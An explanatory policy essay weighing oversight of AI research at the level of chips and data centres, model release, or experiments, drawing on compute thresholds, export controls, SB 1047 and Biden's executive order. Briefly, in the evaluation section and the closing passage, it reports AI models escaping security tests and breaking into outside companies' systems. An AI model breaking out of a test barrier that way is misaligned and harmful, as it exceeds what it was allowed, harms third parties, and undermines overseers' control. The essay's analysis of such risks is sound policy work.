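# Where oversight of AI research should apply: computing infrastructure or the experiments themselves

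## What AI research consists of and where a rule could attach

AI research consists of designing, training and testing AI models. The models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software tunes these parameters by processing very large amounts of text and other data. The few companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, all depend on computing power, or compute, from specialised chips in very large data centres. Governments have begun to write rules for this work, and the drafters have to decide what each rule should apply to.

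Infrastructure oversight applies to chips, data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out, regardless of what is run on them. Release oversight applies when a developer offers a model to outsiders, or when someone puts it to a particular use. Experiment oversight applies to a particular training run, test or line of research, before or while it happens.

A rule that applies at one point in AI development can miss what happens at another. A register of data centres lists buildings and their owners, but not the experiments run inside them. A licence to sell a model comes after the developer has built it. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of American law, therefore treats limits on developing and releasing models separately from limits on AI research itself, and looks to the Atomic Energy Act for a precedent for classifying research. The dispute is largely about whether overseeing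 infrastructure alone would leave the most consequential risks unregulated. Judging that requires knowing what happens between installing the chips and selling the model.

### One model, from chips to customers

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of such a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment. This division suits the paper's subject, the compute used in each phase, but it is too coarse for questions of oversight because it doesn't treat testing and the developer's own use of the model as separate phases.

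The company needs chips first, and it may well not own them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. This stage therefore involves chip makers, the company that rents out the hardware, an electricity supplier, a local authority that issues permits, and the AI company that uses the hardware.

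AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognise them in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations. The analysts count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat a building sheds, and from that how much electricity its servers draw. For one Google building in Omaha, they estimated from seven cooling towers that it had 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. But the analysts sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it, because rental deals are often secret and one site can run many jobs for several tenants at once.

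Before committing a large block of chips to a full model, researchers run trial experiments. They train small models with a changed design, a new mixture of data or a different training method, and check whether any gain persists as the models grow. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explaining that a laboratory wants to know it has the algorithm right before it starts a long and costly run. A trial leaves behind code, measurements and perhaps a model that nobody keeps. Outsiders see none of this, and a cloud host sees only a customer using chips that the customer has already rented.

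Experiments that are small individually can together use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments may account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

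The large training run, or pre-training, comes next. Engineers join thousands of chips into one cluster and feed the 20 trillion tokens through the model, which predicts each next token while the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The result is a file of 200 billion numbers, the model's weights, that fits on a portable hard drive. Outsiders can find out more about this stage than about any other inside a laboratory. The host has to set aside the cluster. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) expects the developer to estimate the compute before the run begins, since the developer has already planned and allocated it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, adds that compute providers might be able to verify the amount without access to proprietary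 information. A satellite photograph, however, will not show whether a run is under way.

A model fresh from pre-training is good at continuing text. To get it to write working software or carry out long tasks, researchers use reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's parameters to favour whatever scored well. The model needs environments to practise in, such as simulated computers or code with tests to pass, so it already takes actions during training. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that this kind of enhancement typically needs much less compute than pre-training. A year later Erben and colleagues found that the phases had become harder to tell apart, and that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, as developers drew more of their gains from other techniques. Denain and Wu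 note that reinforcement learning also uses a lot of inference, the ordinary running of a model to produce output, so its use of hardware resembles serving customers more than it resembles pre-training.

Next, or more often at the same time, the laboratory's own staff and sometimes outside assessors run dangerous-capability evaluations. To test whether the model can break into a computer system, for instance, they give it tools and a target. The setup consists of a copy of the model, some machines for it to attack, and a barrier between those machines and the internet. The barrier is important because in 2026 AI agents got out of tests of this sort and into the systems of real companies. The public learns what the developer chooses to publish about the results.

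Internal deployment often starts well before any customer sees the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system in development, an internally deployed system is already doing real work. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may give it permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. Governments cannot reliably determine which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

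The last stage is release, when the developer runs copies of the model on many servers behind an app or a programming interface, or posts the weights online for anyone to download. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors then scrutinize the model, and government officials notice it too. In 2026 the White House intervened in the deployment of Anthropic's model Mythos, although Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment.

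### Three things people call infrastructure

All sides of this debate use the word "infrastructure", which can mean at least three things. The first is the chips, data centres and cloud hosts. The second is the research environment inside a laboratory, meaning the isolated computers and networks on which staff train and test unreleased models, and the permissions that control what a model may access. The third is the channels through which a developer serves a finished model, such as the app, the programming interface and the download site.

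Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up different kinds of rules. Someone who proposes to "regulate the infrastructure and leave research alone" may have a register of large data centres in mind, while a listener may think the proposal includes a duty on laboratories to cut their test machines off from the internet. That duty concerns equipment, but it also dictates how an experiment is run, so a researcher would rightly regard it as a rule about research. Similarly, a duty to screen users of a programming interface concerns servers, but it governs who may use a released model.

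Cloud companies add to the confusion because they sell both computing power and access to AI models. Amazon, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and sells its own customers access to Anthropic's models. A duty to verify customers' identities would be infrastructure oversight in the first business and release oversight in the second. The cases can't be separated by hardware either. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to serve users.

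The definitions at the start of this section classify rules by what they control. Infrastructure oversight covers only chips, data centres and cloud hosts. Rules for the research environment count as experiment oversight, and rules for the serving channels count as release oversight.

### Four things people call an experiment

The term "experiment" is just as loose. A large training run is an experiment because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do at the end. Such runs are rare and expensive, and each produces a set of weights that someone could steal or misuse. A test of dangerous capabilities needs far less compute and produces knowledge, some of it reassuring. The hazard is what the model does during the test if the barrier fails.

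A single small algorithmic trial will rarely hurt anyone, but it can reveal a method that makes every later model more capable for the same compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented with amounts of data and compute similar to what had been available before. However, showing that a method still works at scale can take a great many chips.

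Research done by AI systems is the newest kind and the hardest to define. A model writes the training code, starts the trials, reads the results and chooses what to try next, with varying degrees of human supervision. This work can include any of the other kinds of research, and it can change the tools that later experiments depend on. Kwon and Casper argue that when a system can call on other AI systems, modify their code and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the federal government should have visibility into both internally deployed frontier models and the growing automation of AI research, which shows that a rule can target this kind of work directly.

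People who call the review of experiments hopeless and people who call it feasible can both be right, because they tend to have different experiments in mind. Those who call it hopeless tend to be thinking of algorithmic trials, which a laboratory runs in great numbers, and the others of large training runs, which are few.

### The size of a training run

Of the four, only the large training run comes with a simple number on which to hang a rule. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total over a run measures its size. For a large dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission gives this approximation:

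C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about four. For the model in the example:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

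That falls between the two best-known legal thresholds for training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission allows estimates an error of 30%, but the example exceeds the threshold even at the bottom of that range, about 1.7 × 10²⁵. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The example would remain below that threshold, at 9.6 × 10²⁵, even with twice the parameters and twice the tokens.

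The same quantity can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. With 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the run would take about four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so a run that crosses the European threshold could occupy just over one per cent of a leading laboratory's chips for a month.

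The European Commission tells developers that they need not count compute for evaluations or attack tests, nor for exploratory projects that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The compute total therefore excludes almost all of two of the four kinds of experiment, capability tests and algorithmic trials. The wording does not make clear how to count compute when an AI system learnt and applied the lessons by itself.

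### Which oversight reaches which stage

In the table below, a form of oversight reaches a stage if a rule of that form could set conditions on what happens at that stage. Seeing a trace of the activity, such as a customer's use of rented chips, is not enough. The entries describe what each form could do under a well-designed law, regardless of what current law provides.

| Stage | Infrastructure oversight | Release oversight | Experiment oversight |
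|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Yes: owner, location, power, tenants | No | No, until someone runs an experiment there |
| Small trial experiments | Trace only: use of rented chips | No | Yes, if the rule can define which trials matter |
| Large training run | Yes, as to size and timing; not content | Only afterwards, through conditions on offering the model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | In part: chip use, which resembles serving customers | Only afterwards, as above | Yes, including the tasks and the practice grounds |
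| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Trace at most: the computing load is small | In part: can demand results before release, but comes too late to govern the test | Yes, including the barrier around the test |
| Internal deployment | Trace only: use of chips | Only if the law counts a developer's own use | Yes where the model does research; no for ordinary office work |
| Release | In part: the servers, not the terms of access | Yes | No |

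## The case for overseeing chips, data centres and cloud providers

The case for overseeing infrastructure starts with the fact that chips are easier to find and count than anything else that goes into AI research. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made this case at length in 2024. They agree that governments can influence AI development more effectively through compute than through data, algorithms or people, but they prescribe no particular policy and disagree about which of the measures they describe would be desirable, if any.

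### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Compute is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide. Some proponents accept that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote.

Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for instance by unplugging it. A researcher has to own or rent chips, and two customers cannot use the same computing power at once. Data and algorithms lack this property. Once someone publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

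Compute is also easy to quantify. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of talent, since citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. Respect for privacy and freedom of thought also rightly limits what a state may do to control people.

Finally, very few companies design and make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors for data centres. A rule that binds these few firms can reach almost every large AI developer. It can also leave ordinary computing alone, because by one estimate fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres.

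The case for overseeing compute depends on compute having a large effect on results. From 2010, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, and developers kept paying for more because larger runs reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, since both are scarce physical inputs to powerful technologies and inspectors can track them. They call the analogy imperfect, partly because enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model. An inspector can therefore learn much more about an owner's plans from finding highly enriched uranium than from finding a hall full of chips.

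### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The paper describes three uses for control over computing infrastructure, including visibility and allocation. Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI, through public information on data centres, reports from cloud providers or a register of chips. Allocation means influencing what gets built and who builds it. A government might subsidise computing time for climate or health research, spread capacity among more countries, or try to change the overall pace of progress.

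Enforcement means responding to violations or making them physically difficult. Chip makers could limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could connect enough of them for a frontier training run. They could also build chips that stop working when a licence expires. The most drastic proposal would let a large run start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as permissive action links keep a single person from arming a nuclear weapon. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" calls this proposal speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios.

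Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on deployment, the stage at which people put a model to use. But they doubt that such rules would be enough for the most severe risks, which is why a government might also oversee development. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so the authorities could not find every copy, and fines would do little to deter thieves who stole the weights. The harm can also spread far beyond where the model is used. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can circulate without the model.

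According to the same paper, such risks could also arise from a model that a company uses only internally, and could be worse there because the model may have easier access to private code and its own weights. This supports rules on development, with compute as the most practical way to find the developers, but it does not show that counting chips would reveal the danger.

### How the instruments fit together

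The company in the earlier example, which plans a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on rented chips, would have to notify the government under a compute threshold such as the European Union's. This kind of threshold applies to any developer that expects to exceed a set amount of training compute. A similar threshold for clusters of chips can require the owner to report where a cluster is and how fast it can run.

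A regulator that relies on developers to report their own work cannot tell who has failed to report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries. Under a know-your-customer rule modelled on banks' checks, providers would verify the identity of anyone renting a large block of chips. Sastry and colleagues think providers could pick out these customers using information they already have, such as chip-hours, types of chip and how the chips are networked. People who rent a little server space would notice no change.

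The provider would then keep records of how much compute each large customer used. Most of these records already exist because providers bill by the chip-hour. After an incident, they could help investigators link a model to a real company. The provider could also use them to check what developers declare. If a developer declares a run just below the threshold but its rented chips could have done five times as much work, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. A provider can probably distinguish large-scale training from running a model for users, but without the customer's code and data it cannot confirm details such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

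As an enforcer, the provider could refuse chips to a developer without a required licence, or shut down a model spreading through networks like a computer worm. Sastry and colleagues would leave such decisions to public rules because a provider earns money by granting access. Heim and colleagues also want providers to secure the models they host against theft. They cite the examples of airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks, which keep records and block illicit transfers.

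The scheme is weaker where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google and Meta. Heim and colleagues say that a company's use of its own chips must count like any customer's. This closes the legal loophole, but the regulator loses its independent source of information and must again rely on what the developer reports about itself. Heim and colleagues also say that success depends on other countries joining, because developers could otherwise move their work to places with laxer rules.

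Chip tracking follows hardware after it is sold. Sastry and colleagues describe a register to which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip, with auditors looking for missing chips. Secretly making untracked chips would be very hard, given what a modern chip factory requires. In 2024, there was still no settled way to give each chip a cheap, tamper-resistant identity. A chip can also report its own location. One method times the chip's reply to a server at a known place, since the delay sets a maximum distance between them.

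### Executive Order 14110

The United States tried several of these instruments under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to Sastry and colleagues, the order required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results.

The general notification threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, was more than any developer had yet used for a single training run. At the chip speeds and rental prices the paper assumes, that much compute would have cost about $500 million in early 2024, so no university laboratory or start-up would have reached the threshold by accident. The paper's figure of at least $100 million fits a run a fifth of that size, which is roughly its estimate of the compute used for GPT-4.

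For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower, because such models might help design biological weapons even when trained with far less compute. Even that threshold may have been too high, since AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer operations to train. The lower threshold also meant the government had to ask what data a model was trained on, as well as how much compute it used.

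The reporting threshold for clusters was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at half its peak, such a cluster would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. A cluster half the size would need about seven weeks. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the run.

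The order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to cover domestic customers at the frontier too, so that the government could see risks arising at home.

The order was revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalised the cloud rule. Because the order was in force for only fifteen months and its main threshold was above every earlier training run, it left little evidence of how well such reporting works. It does show how a compute threshold can trigger other kinds of oversight. The duty to share safety tests concerned the experiment itself, and the amount of compute only determined which developers had that duty.

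### Export controls and chip tracking in late 2026

American rules on compute now mainly target China. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips there. Chinese companies responded by renting access to chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

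In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

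The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800, so the limit comes to about 760 chips. That is close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which comes from the news site TechCrunch. At half speed, 760 chips would take about two years to complete the 2.4 × 10²⁵ run in the example. The rule thus applies to computing power far below what a frontier laboratory uses, and less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

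Suppliers must record how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule can later cover chips already installed if the data centre changes whom it serves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres that share their work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a listed company.

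One exclusion covers access used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, if someone files for it with BIS. The government cannot apply that exclusion without asking what the chips are used for. Apart from this exclusion, the rule depends on who the customer is, so an American laboratory can run any experiment on 100,000 chips without coming under the remote-access limit.

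Congress may soon add to these controls. By early December 2026, according to the unnamed sources of Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None was yet law:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location, or checking the inventory, of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
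- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against remote access.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing power. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that it passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not cleared the Senate by mid-November. The Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June, is less demanding. Cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department under that bill, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

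The feasibility of chip tracking has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That is one side's account of a conversation, with nothing in writing. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own software for locating chips, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

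Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is, and the details of the law may matter more than the technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March accepts "periodic" inspections as one of several permitted methods. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the final text may differ, but the objection is sound.

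A regulator learns even less from local limits on building data centres. Some communities have suspended or restricted construction because of the power and land the buildings use. A planning authority examines a building's footprint, noise and demand on the grid. The same building could be used to recommend films, answer chatbot users or train a model to write software, and its tenants can switch between these uses without a new permit. A moratorium also doesn't affect existing data centres or what people run in them. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which would at least give officials an idea of capacity.

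### Counting chips without judging science

The strongest reason to oversee only infrastructure is that the state does not have to judge the content of science. An official can count chips without deciding whether a training method is promising, dangerous or a waste of money. The same threshold applies to favoured and unpopular companies, and a court can check the count. A body that approves experiments would have to predict what each might discover, often with less expertise than the applicants, and could delay good work or leak trade secrets. Governments have also rarely managed to control ideas, including research methods, without controlling the people who have them.

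This reason supports some uses of compute much better than others. It applies to registering chips or reporting the size of a cluster, but not to allocation, because an official who directs computing time to beneficial research has to decide which research is beneficial. It also does not apply to the proposal to let several parties veto a training run. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the veto-holders would need to know the relevant features of the run, some of which are secret. They hope that cryptography could one day prove that a run complies with a rule without revealing anything else, perhaps by sending the regulator a single bit, though someone would still have to write the rule.

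### What a compute threshold lets through

Sastry and colleagues say that governing compute is only part of AI governance. Most importantly, they concede that some small-scale uses, such as specialised military AI, could still pose major risks. Harmful changes to a finished model can also be very cheap. They cite researchers who used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had released. Rules on large data centres would not cover that work.

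The problem grows over time, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, and each dollar buys more. If the requirement halves every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, well below either of the best-known thresholds. One reply is that the most capable models of any given year will still need the most compute, as long as larger runs keep producing better models. Oversight would then still cover the leading developers, but it would not help with a capability that is dangerous no matter who has it or how many better models exist. Splitting training among many smaller sites would make it even harder to detect, and export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry.

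The paper also warns about too much control. Reports on computing could expose private information, and a government database of frontier training runs would be a target for spies. Hackers could use a remote off-switch to attack the systems it was meant to protect. The paper therefore recommends exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing from the rules. This protects ordinary users, but a regulator who follows the advice gives up monitoring small experiments.

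Critics call compute a poor proxy for risk. Two training runs that use equal compute may produce one harmless model and one that can break into banks, depending on the data and the training tasks. Erben and colleagues found a weaker link between pre-training compute and capability, which supports the critics. Defenders answer that a compute threshold is only a first filter, used to identify the few developers who deserve a closer look, and that tests of the model can follow. The threshold also works before training begins, when there is no model to test. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute a high-level proxy that is good for general-purpose frontier models but less reliable for some narrow capabilities. They expect better measures to permit more precise rules.

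The reply largely answers the complaint about harmless large models, since their developers lose only some time to paperwork. It is weak on dangerous small models, because nobody examines those that fall below the threshold. Biden's order addressed this problem in biology by setting a lower threshold, but its drafters could do so only because they already knew which kind of data worried them. A laboratory that had reported its clusters and its largest training runs would not have had to report an experiment on a few hundred chips, whatever its researchers hoped to learn from it.

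## The case for regulating release and use while leaving research free

Many computer scientists and company heads would apply the law to products and to what people do with them. They would regulate a medical device or a self-driving car that contains AI, but not the training runs and tests that came before it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in 2021 that he favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In January 2026 he told a group of British parliamentarians, "Do not regulate research and development", according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He also called for regulation wherever a deployed system may have a big impact on people's rights, the same report says.

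Andrew Ng, who helped found the research group Google Brain, set out the position more fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He compares AI to the electric motor, which is a technology, and a blender or car built around it is an application. He argues that a regulator can list the dangers of a blender, but not those of motors in general. Ng classes a model that a company is still testing, and has not offered to any user, as a technology, and calls it "essentially a piece of math".

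### Context, size and reach

Ng objects to compute thresholds for the same reason. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can drive a dangerous medical device or a machine in a weapons laboratory. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one. He would judge risk by the type of application and its reach, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project that tests on 100 people.

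Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, use cars to make a similar argument. A careful driver in a large pick-up truck at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager in a small Fiat at 90. A model trained mostly on records from North American hospitals may fail in a rural African clinic, however much compute went into it. They conclude that a low-compute system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a high-compute model "confined to a research lab". They propose that developers disclose what data they trained on and that auditors check which uses the model suits.

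This argument is convincing for bias, errors and bad advice, which do harm when somebody relies on them. But Frazier and Reddie accept compute as a rough proxy for capability in what they call edge cases, such as autonomous scientific discovery and synthetic biology. People who want to oversee research worry about these cases, among others, so the two sides are partly arguing about different harms.

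General-purpose models also make it harder to separate a technology from its applications. A speaker quoted on openparliament.ca, which carries Canadian parliamentary proceedings, said that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one by one would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole".

### Prediction, paperwork and political control

Another argument is that nobody can know beforehand what a model will do. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) points out that a certifier would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded the software company Databricks, would keep pre-release testing as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous independent assessment of systems in use, with legal protection for companies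 that report problems and fix them quickly.

He makes this argument against tests before release, but it applies even more to approving experiments, since researchers run experiments to find out what they don't know. However, if nobody can foresee what a model will do with a new tool, the laboratory can't be sure that the model will stay inside the test. Unpredictability is therefore a good argument against approving experiments by their expected results, but not against requiring a strong barrier around them.

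Review also burdens a small organisation proportionally more than a large one. Ng suspects some large companies of wanting licences and reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and LeCun warned the British parliamentarians of "regulatory capture by big tech". Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress, the investor Steve Eisman accused AI companies of trying to "manufacture a crisis" to bring about regulation. A warning can still be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Whether a rule hurts small laboratories depends mostly on its threshold and the work it requires.

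The last argument is that officials who can approve experiments could abuse that power for political ends, by favouring friendly laboratories or stopping work that embarrasses the government. In June 2026, when the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). But the ban restricted access to finished models, so leaving research free would not have prevented it, and a government with wide powers over release could do the same again. The danger of abuse is a reason to keep official powers narrow and open to challenge in court, whichever stage they apply to.

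### California's SB 1047

These arguments could be applied to a concrete proposal in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Training at that scale cost about $500 million in early 2024, so the cost condition excluded nobody at first. It would have begun to matter once cheaper computing let smaller firms afford such runs.

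Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to shut down promptly the training and every copy it controlled;
- write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down;
- publish that protocol, with secrets removed, and send it to the state's Attorney General.

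Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little supervision; and other similarly serious harms.

Before using the model for anything beyond training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep the test results and install safeguards. The developer could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the rules covered internal deployment as well as release. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation ($50 million on a $500 million run) and 30% for later ones.

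Operators of large computing clusters had to apply know-your-customer checks to any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, fearing it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose start-up had raised $230 million, argued that it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). The $100 million condition only partly addresses the concern about small developers. Few of them would have trained a covered model, but many build on models that larger companies give away. Because the bill also covered copies and many modified versions,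 a company that published its weights would have had to take reasonable care over how others might use them, and some companies might have stopped publishing them.

The legislature dropped a proposed regulatory division and a perjury penalty from SB 1047, which then passed by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on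 evidence about what AI systems can do.

The point about small models supports covering more developers, and the point about basic functions supports covering fewer uses, but neither shows that research should be free of regulation. Newsom himself wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions, and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

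The bill also restricted experiments less than its reputation suggests. Its ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The protocol and a general duty of care applied to tests of hacking skills, but only with respect to critical harm. If a model had broken into another company during a test, the developer would have had to report it only if the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

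### Can an unreleased model harm outsiders?

The case for free research assumes that a model cannot harm outsiders until someone releases it or puts it to use. But models have entered outsiders' systems during tests in which no customer was using them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that its own models had entered three other organisations' systems.

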